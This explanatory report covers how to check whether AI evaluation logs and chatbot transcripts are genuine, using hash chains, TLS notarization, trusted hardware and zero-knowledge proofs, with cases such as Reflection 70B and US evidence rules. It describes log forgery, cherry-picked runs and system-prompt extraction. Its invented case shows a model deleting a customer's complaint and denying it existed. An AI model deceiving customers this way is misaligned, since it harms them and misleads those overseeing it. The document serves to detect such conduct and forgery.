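The last hash, called the head, therefore depends on every entry and on their order. Suppose a log contains three test scores and uses a toy hash function that keeps only the last two digits of 7h + r, where h is the previous hash (0 for the first entry) and r is the current score.

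| Entry | Original score | Hash | Altered score | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 71 | 05 | 81 | 15 |
| 3 | 58 | 93 | 58 | 63 |

If the evaluator published the head as 93 and later raised the second score from 71 to 81, a reader who recalculated the chain would get 63 and know that something had changed. The toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the third score to 88 would bring the head back to 93. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

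The chain protects the log only after the evaluator publishes the head. Before then, the evaluator could raise the second score, recalculate the hashes and publish 63, and the chain would look normal. Readers also need evidence of when the evaluator published the head, which could come from a timestamping service or a public log that the evaluator can't rewrite. Publishing a new head after every run leaves less time for changes.

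A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the evaluator invented the first score of 62, the later hashes would still be consistent. The chain doesn't show whether this was the only log either, because an evaluator could keep ten chains and publish only the head of the best one.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain normally requires all the entries. This is a problem if an evaluator wants to publish one transcript but keep the others private, for example to avoid leaking test questions. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains.

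With four entries, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)), where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the entries. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the evaluator reveals the entry, d and H(a, b). The reader hashes the entry to get c, calculates the root and compares it with the published one. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, and needs only ten extra hashes for 1,024 transcripts. The evaluator should add random text to short entries before hashing them, or someone could guess a hidden entry such as "refund approved" and confirm the guess by hashing it.

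Once the evaluator has published the root, readers can choose which transcripts to see. If 5 of 100 transcripts are forgeries and a reader asks for 20 at random, there is a 68% chance that the sample includes at least one forgery. The reader would still need another test, such as a replay, to recognize it, because the tree shows only that the transcript was in the log when the evaluator published the root.

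### TLS notarization

Software normally connects to an API using TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. The server proves its identity with a certificate at the start, but after that both sides use shared secret keys. The user could therefore encrypt an invented reply exactly as the server would, so a recording of the connection doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

TLSNotary, an open-source system, fixes this by involving a second party, called the notary, while the connection is open:

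1. The user's software and the notary set up the connection together. Each has only a share of the secret keys, but the server sees an ordinary connection.
2. They encrypt the request together, without the notary learning what it says.
3. The user's software commits to the encrypted reply before it has everything needed to forge one.
4. The notary signs the commitments.
5. The user reveals the server's certificate and chosen parts of the exchange. A checker compares them with the signed commitments.

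A proof that a particular server sent particular data can be made without the provider's cooperation, so evaluators could use one with closed models. It doesn't prove which model ran, so the checker still has to trust the provider about that. If the server belongs to a relay, the proof shows only what the relay sent, including any false model name.

The checker also has to trust that the user and the notary didn't collude, because between them they have the complete keys. A checker who is available during the evaluation can avoid this problem by acting as the notary.

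The user needs to be able to hide part of the exchange because it includes the secret API key, which would let others use the account. But the user could also hide a system prompt that told the model to misbehave, so a checker should insist on seeing the entire request apart from the API key. DECO, a related system, can also prove a statement about hidden data without revealing it.

The joint computation is much slower than an ordinary connection and has typically added tens of megabytes of traffic even to a short exchange. Data the user sends adds much more overhead than data the user receives. This is a problem for conversations with language models because callers usually resend the whole history, so ten requests that each add one kilobyte total 55 kilobytes. Notarizing only the last request would reduce this overhead, but it would include the earlier assistant turns only as text from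 the caller, who could have invented them.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. A provider could run a model in a TEE and give customers evidence of what it ran, a process called remote attestation:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. That software checks the hash of the model's weights before using them.
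2. The software creates a signing key inside the TEE.
3. The hardware signs a report with the software's hash and the new public key. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
4. For each request, the software signs the input and output with its key.
5. The checker verifies both signatures and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

Without the fourth step, the attestation wouldn't be connected to any particular answer. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, object that even if a model is running in a TEE, nobody can verify that the server uses it to answer requests. This is a good objection to attestations that cover only the loaded model, but it doesn't apply if the protected software signs each answer with a key that never leaves the TEE. Phala and NEAR AI, which host open models in TEEs, have offered such signatures.

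The checker needs to know which hashes to expect. For an open model, anyone can hash the published weights and, if the software's source code is public, rebuild and hash the software too. For a closed model, the developer could publish a hash of the weights. Matching hashes would show that the same weights answered every request, but only the developer could confirm that those weights are, say, Claude Opus 5.5.

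How much a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows a model down depends on the hardware. *Trust, but Verify* cites a slowdown of up to a factor of two on ordinary processors. For a large model on a graphics chip such as Nvidia's H100, the slowdown can be under 10%, because most of the extra work is encrypting data as it enters and leaves the chip, and the model spends most of its time computing. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs promising for proving which model ran, but note that TEEs depend on specific hardware and on providers choosing to use it.

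A computer's owner can sometimes fake an attestation, although *Trust, but Verify* states that they can't. Researchers have extracted secret signing keys by attaching equipment to the connection between a processor and its memory. Someone with a stolen key can sign false attestations on a different computer. This kind of attack requires physical access to a machine, but the provider has that access, and attestation is meant to guard against a dishonest provider. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key once they learn of the theft. Older attestations made with that key then become doubtful, unless independent evidence dates them to before the theft.

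### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights produced an output from a given input, without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to those weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that it did every step of the calculation correctly. The checker verifies the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. Unlike a TEE, the proof doesn't require trust in a hardware manufacturer, but it does depend on sound mathematics and on software without serious bugs.

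The main obstacle has been the time needed to generate proofs. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of the input through the network) of a 13-billion-parameter model. They also cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 30-token message would take about 22 hours. The newer system was slower, apparently in part because it was a general-purpose tool for converting many kinds of models.

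Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that, for a 2,000-token answer, zkLLM would take about 23 days to produce the commitments and 18 days to produce the proofs. This may overstate the time needed to check a finished transcript. A provider should be able to commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment. One forward pass can also give the model's predictions at every position in an existing text, so a single larger proof might replace 2,000 separate ones. Newer systems may be faster, but proofs would have to improve enormously to be practical for every request to a large model.

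*Trust, but Verify* promotes a rival to zero-knowledge proofs, in which computers on a network vote on each other's answers. Two of its other reasons for rejecting the proofs are weak. First, it says they need over 25 gigabytes of memory for a model with only one million parameters. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter model in the zkLLM test would have needed about 325 terabytes, so the figure evidently describes a much less efficient method. Second, it argues that a provider could fake the proof if the model is open. That seems wrong, because the security of these proofs doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret.

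A proof that covers only the forward pass has the same weakness as an activation fingerprint, because a forger with the weights could produce a valid proof for text the model never wrote. To establish authorship, the proof also has to cover how the software picked each token, and the random numbers used must be ones the forger couldn't choose.

### Tool results and unpublished runs

Even a perfect proof of the model's computation would leave an agent's record open to forgery, because the model writes only part of it. In the bicycle shop example, the proof would confirm that the model refused a refund after reading "purchased 41 days ago", but not that the purchase date was correct. To protect the whole record, the shop's order system would have to sign its result as well. Its signature should cover the order number, the time and a hash of the model's tool call, so that nobody could reuse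 a genuine result from another order or an earlier lookup. A checker could then follow the signatures from the customer's request to the tool call, the result and the refusal.

When a model acts in the outside world, the system where the action takes place has to sign the record of it. A signature on a model's message that it sent a payment proves only that the model wrote the message. The bank would have to sign a receipt to show that the payment happened.

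Signing each run doesn't show whether the evaluator left out other runs, since every published run may be genuine and correctly signed. To address this, the evaluator could register a test with the provider in advance, and the provider could number the runs and include the number in each signature. If the evaluator then published only run 37, readers would know that at least 36 others existed. A signed total at the end of the test would also reveal any later runs. The evaluator could still rehearse the test under another account and register it only after finding a prompt that gives the desired result.

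## Authenticating evaluation logs and chat records in practice

Providers rarely sign what their models write, so most checkers have only an ordinary log or a screenshot. How much they can verify depends largely on what the evaluator saved at the time. Two well-known disputes over evaluation results show how much a retest can establish when the model's weights are public. Chatbot records have appeared in at least a dozen US court cases, where the parties have mostly argued about privacy and privilege.

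### What a checkable log contains

Each item in a log makes a particular check possible. The last column of the table shows what the Inspect format provides.

| Item | What it lets a checker do | In an Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Test or replay the right model | Yes, if the evaluator and API used the full name |
| Full prompts and tool outputs | Reconstruct the context | Yes, for every test item |
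| Settings and seed | Replay the sampling | The requested values, which an API may ignore |
| Raw API requests and responses | Find hidden tags and altered messages | The first few calls, or all of them if the evaluator asks for it |
| Scoring code | Recalculate the scores | The code version, but the checker needs access to the code |
| All attempts | Detect selected runs | One log per task run, with no sign of a missing one |
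| Hash published before the results | Detect later changes | The evaluator has to add this |

The command-line option `--log-model-api` saves every raw call. An evaluator who expects a dispute should turn it on, because the raw calls are the closest record of what the model received. If another model graded the answers, the log also needs to include that model's version, prompts and replies.

A complete list of attempts is the hardest item to supply. When a run fails partway, Inspect's retry command keeps the old log, writes a new one and reuses the finished test items where possible. But an evaluator who dislikes the early results could interrupt the run, delete its log and start again, and the new log would look like the only one. To guard against this, the evaluator can publish a hash of the prompts, scoring code and planned number of runs before starting, and a hash of all the logs before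 announcing any scores. Readers can then at least check whether the published runs match the plan.

UK AISI also provides a command, `inspect log export-config`, that turns a log into a configuration file for running the same test again. The new answers will differ, so the checker should compare rates rather than individual answers. If misbehavior appears in 30 of 100 logged runs but only 2 of 100 new ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still be due to an unannounced model update, a missing instruction, or a forged log.

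The SWE-bench team has asked entrants to its agent benchmark since 2024 to submit their agents' step-by-step records along with the proposed bug fixes. Anyone can run the benchmark's tests on those fixes and recalculate the score. This verifies that the fixes work, but not that the named model wrote them rather than a different model or a person.

### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, announced Reflection 70B, which he presented as the best open model in the world. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested the published weights and found they did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model Reflection was supposedly based on. According to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and mixed several models' weights, and that the version hosted internally did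 better.

Shumer then gave selected testers a private API. Artificial Analysis got impressive results from it, though still below the original claims. In a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, Artificial Analysis added that it could not verify what it had been testing. A later set of published weights again did significantly worse.

Users had meanwhile begun to suspect that the hosted API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A thread started by gileneo, *🚩 Report*, lists their evidence: how the API split text into tokens, how it handled a particular tag, a system message users got it to reveal, and its answers to questions about its identity.

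The token evidence was probably the best of these. Llama and Claude split text into tokens differently, so if a caller asks each to repeat a long word with a five-token limit, they may stop at different letters. A hidden system prompt can change a model's stated name but not its tokenizer. When one user objected that a downloaded copy of Reflection behaved normally, someone replied in Enigrand's thread *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5* that the accusation concerned the API, so tests of a local copy couldn't answer it.

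The retests settled the claim about performance, since anyone could download the weights and repeat the tests, but they couldn't show which model the API had been serving. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company supplied the training data, later published a post-mortem in which he denied any substitution and blamed a bug in the evaluation code for some inflated scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* describes continued skepticism, including from a researcher who asked why it had taken a month to publish the weights. The users' evidence makes substitution likely, at least for some requests, but nobody can now repeat their tests on the API as it was that September.

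### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on the leaderboard LMArena (now Arena). In the announcement, Meta said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that its answers differed from those of the leaderboard version, which were long, chatty and full of emojis.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score for outsiders to read. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

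The records and votes in this dispute were genuine, but the configuration was misleading because readers mistook one version's score for another's. A log labeled only "Llama 4 Maverick" would have hidden the problem. The dispute was much easier to settle than the one over Reflection's API because Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently, and LMArena could test both versions under the same conditions.

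### Evaluations that outsiders can verify

A retest is impossible if the developer won't share the weights and the evaluator won't share the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware described earlier. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions and scoring code, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs the score and hashes of everything that produced it. A customer can later check that a service is running a model with the same hash. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model.

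An earlier approach used zero-knowledge proofs. South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove that a model with private weights had achieved a stated score on public questions. At the speed reported for the zkLLM proof system, proving a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about nine days, assuming one pass per question. An evaluation of a large model that normally takes ten hours could take less than eleven in protected hardware. Of the two methods, only protected hardware seems practical for large benchmarks for now.

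Neither method would reveal whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions. Such training would make the score misleadingly high, but the proof would still be valid.

### How US courts authenticate records

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is. That evidence can be testimony from a witness who saw the conversation, or distinctive details in the text. For records produced by a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that the system gives accurate results. Some have discussed abolishing that provision because it confuses authenticity with reliability, but *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an official memo warning that this could have unintended consequences for simpler machine records.

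Rule 902 allows some records to be authenticated by a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(11) covers business records, 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and 902(14) covers data copied from a device, usually confirmed by comparing hashes. A certificate under 902(13) establishes only that the record is authentic, and the other side can still argue that its contents are unreliable.

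Judges have seen few disputes about AI forgeries. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 15 judges reported having dealt with a deepfake issue. IBTimes UK (2026), in *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence*, gives the number surveyed as 931, so the share is 1.6%. This figure excludes forgeries that no one challenged.

The committee that drafts the evidence rules therefore decided against changing Rule 901 for now, as its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. But it has drafted Rule 901(c) to keep in reserve. The party claiming a forgery would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

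This draft would work poorly for disputed transcripts. It covers text, so it could apply to a fake Claude log written by another model. It would not apply if a person typed the log by hand or changed "can't" to "can" in a text editor, because the forgery didn't involve generative AI. Those forgeries are the easiest to make, but they would stay under the lower standard.

A general warning that anyone can fake a transcript is unlikely to help in court. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. A party disputing a chat record would need specific evidence, such as a timestamp that doesn't fit or a provider's record that differs.

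### Proposed Rule 707

The better-known proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly offers as AI output, so it wouldn't help a court decide whether a transcript is genuine. Some commentators raise this limitation in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule could, however, apply to the tests used to check a transcript. If a party offered a style classifier's report that Claude wrote a text, and no expert testified about it, Rule 707 would require the report to meet the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony.

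Furman's committee revised the proposal in May 2026 after mixed public comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI produced the result. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Many style classifiers would have difficulty showing such validation because their published accuracies are closed-set results.

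In May, the committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest it could take effect more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either draft is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Courts will probably have to rely on the existing rules for years.

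### Chatbot records in court

A Washington Post review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, since police and litigants don't present everything they obtain. The article describes several of the cases, none of which depended on whether the record was genuine.

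The records came from users' devices and from OpenAI. In Missouri, a student suspected of damaging 17 parked cars agreed to a phone search, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT about it at 3:47 that night. In a Michigan dispute over a job, a salesman's lawyer volunteered a search of the client's devices, which turned up questions to ChatGPT about whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email. In Florida, OpenAI reported a user's threats to the FBI.

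The main legal disputes over AI chat records have been about whether the other side may see them at all. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) compares two federal rulings from February 2026. In one, the court refused to protect a criminal defendant's AI chats. In the other, the court protected the ChatGPT records of a litigant without a lawyer.

Authenticity may have gone undisputed partly because these cases mostly concern what the user typed, which the user's phone, account and other conduct can support. The Florida user, for example, had also sent threatening messages directly to the victim. Both that user and the Missouri student pleaded guilty. Authenticity should matter more when a case depends on what the model replied, as in lawsuits blaming a chatbot for harm, because an edited reply could change who is held responsible.

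### Provider records and screenshots

A provider's own copy is usually the best evidence of what a chatbot said. It can include the account, the time, the exact text and perhaps a system prompt that the user never saw. An employee can certify it under Rule 902. The copy doesn't prove who was using the account, though, and the provider may no longer have it. The provider may also be a party to the case. OpenAI, for example, is defending lawsuits over shootings by ChatGPT users, and a plaintiff in one of them would have good reason to compare the company's copy with one from the user's device.

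A witness has to confirm that a screenshot matches what appeared on the screen. That may be enough to get the screenshot admitted as evidence, but it is weak evidence if the witness made it, because anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to change the words on a page before capturing it. A forensic copy of the phone that holds the chat is better because it can preserve files and timestamps that a forger would also have to alter. But if the app loads its history from the provider's server, the phone may show only what the account contained on the day of the search.

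Investigators may not need to know which account a transcript came from. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence*, law enforcement obtained the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to search by prompt and identify an unknown user. A provider could search for a disputed conversation in the same way, and finding it would be strong evidence that the conversation took place.

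### A worked case: the anonymous log

In this invented case, an anonymous sender gives a reporter an Inspect log that appears to show a closed model, M, handling complaints for the bicycle shop. In the log, a customer complains about faulty brakes, and M deletes the complaint and tells the customer that none was ever filed.

Before any checks, the reporter assigns probabilities to three explanations. The log may be accurate (30%), which includes the possibility that the sender picked it from many runs. M may have written the words in a different context (30%); for example, the log may omit an instruction telling M to delete complaints. M may not have written the words at all (40%).

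The second column of the table shows how likely each result is under each explanation. These figures are guesses, and the calculation treats the checks as independent. The last column applies the likelihood ratios from earlier. Both columns list the explanations in this order: as shown, different context, forged.

| Result | Chance of this result (%) | Probabilities afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
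| Before any checks | – | 30 / 30 / 40 |
| The file has no contradictions | 90 / 80 / 50 | 38 / 34 / 28 |
| M's API accepts the encrypted reasoning | 95 / 20 / 5 | 82 / 15 / 3 |
| M's API reports a mismatch | 5 / 80 / 95 | 3 / 49 / 48 |
| M's API drops the reasoning without an error | No information | 38 / 34 / 28 |
| The style classifier names M | 90 / 90 / 50 | 43 / 39 / 18 |
| The style classifier names another model | 10 / 10 / 50 | 18 / 16 / 66 |
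| The deletion recurs in new runs | 70 / 10 / 10 | 84 / 11 / 5 |
| The deletion never recurs | 30 / 90 / 90 | 20 / 54 / 25 |

**Reading the file** is free. The reporter asks for the original file and all other runs, then looks for contradictions, such as a date before M's release, a setting M's API rejects, or a token count too small for the answer. One clear contradiction could end the inquiry. Finding none is only weak evidence that the file is authentic, because a careful forger would avoid them.

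**Returning the encrypted reasoning** takes one API request, if M's provider has a check like Anthropic's and the sender kept the encrypted blocks. Acceptance would be stronger evidence for the log than any other check this easy could give, provided that M's reasoning continues after the deletion, so that the check covers the deletion. A mismatch would count heavily against the log, though logging software can also cause one by changing a message slightly. Here the API drops the blocks because the reporter's account isn't linked to the sender's, so the probabilities stay at 38%, 34% and 28%.

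**Asking M about the log** also takes little effort, but the reporter skips it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning under the most helpful questioning, but those insertions were about harmless preferences. M might deny producing this log simply because the behavior in it is bad.

**Comparing the log's style** with samples from M and its most likely imitators costs a few dollars. The classifier attributes the log to M, which lowers the probability of forgery to 18%. This result doesn't help distinguish the first two explanations, because M wrote the words in both. M's messages in the log are also short, so the reporter was right to assume that the classifier would often be wrong. A watermark test would have the same limits and requires the provider's permission.

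Running M again costs perhaps tens of dollars. The reporter sends M the recorded conversation up to just before the deletion and collects 200 continuations. If M deletes the complaint in some of them, there is an 84% probability that the log is accurate. The reporter then hardly needs the log, because the new runs are better evidence and come with a complete record.

If M never deletes the complaint in the test, it probably does so less than 1.5% of the time in this context. The most likely explanation, with a probability of 54%, is then that the log leaves something out. The reporter can ask the sender for the original system prompt and raw API requests, and repeat the test with them. The log may also be an accurate record of a very rare event, or M may have changed since the log was made.

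**Asking the provider** comes last because it alerts the company and may take weeks or require a court order. The reporter supplies the response identifiers and timestamps from the log. If the provider confirms the conversation and its context, the question is practically settled, since the admission is against the company's interest. If the provider says its record shows a different system prompt, the second explanation becomes much more likely, though the reporter should ask to see the record. A reply that it has no record of the conversation means little if the retention period has passed or the account had no data retention.
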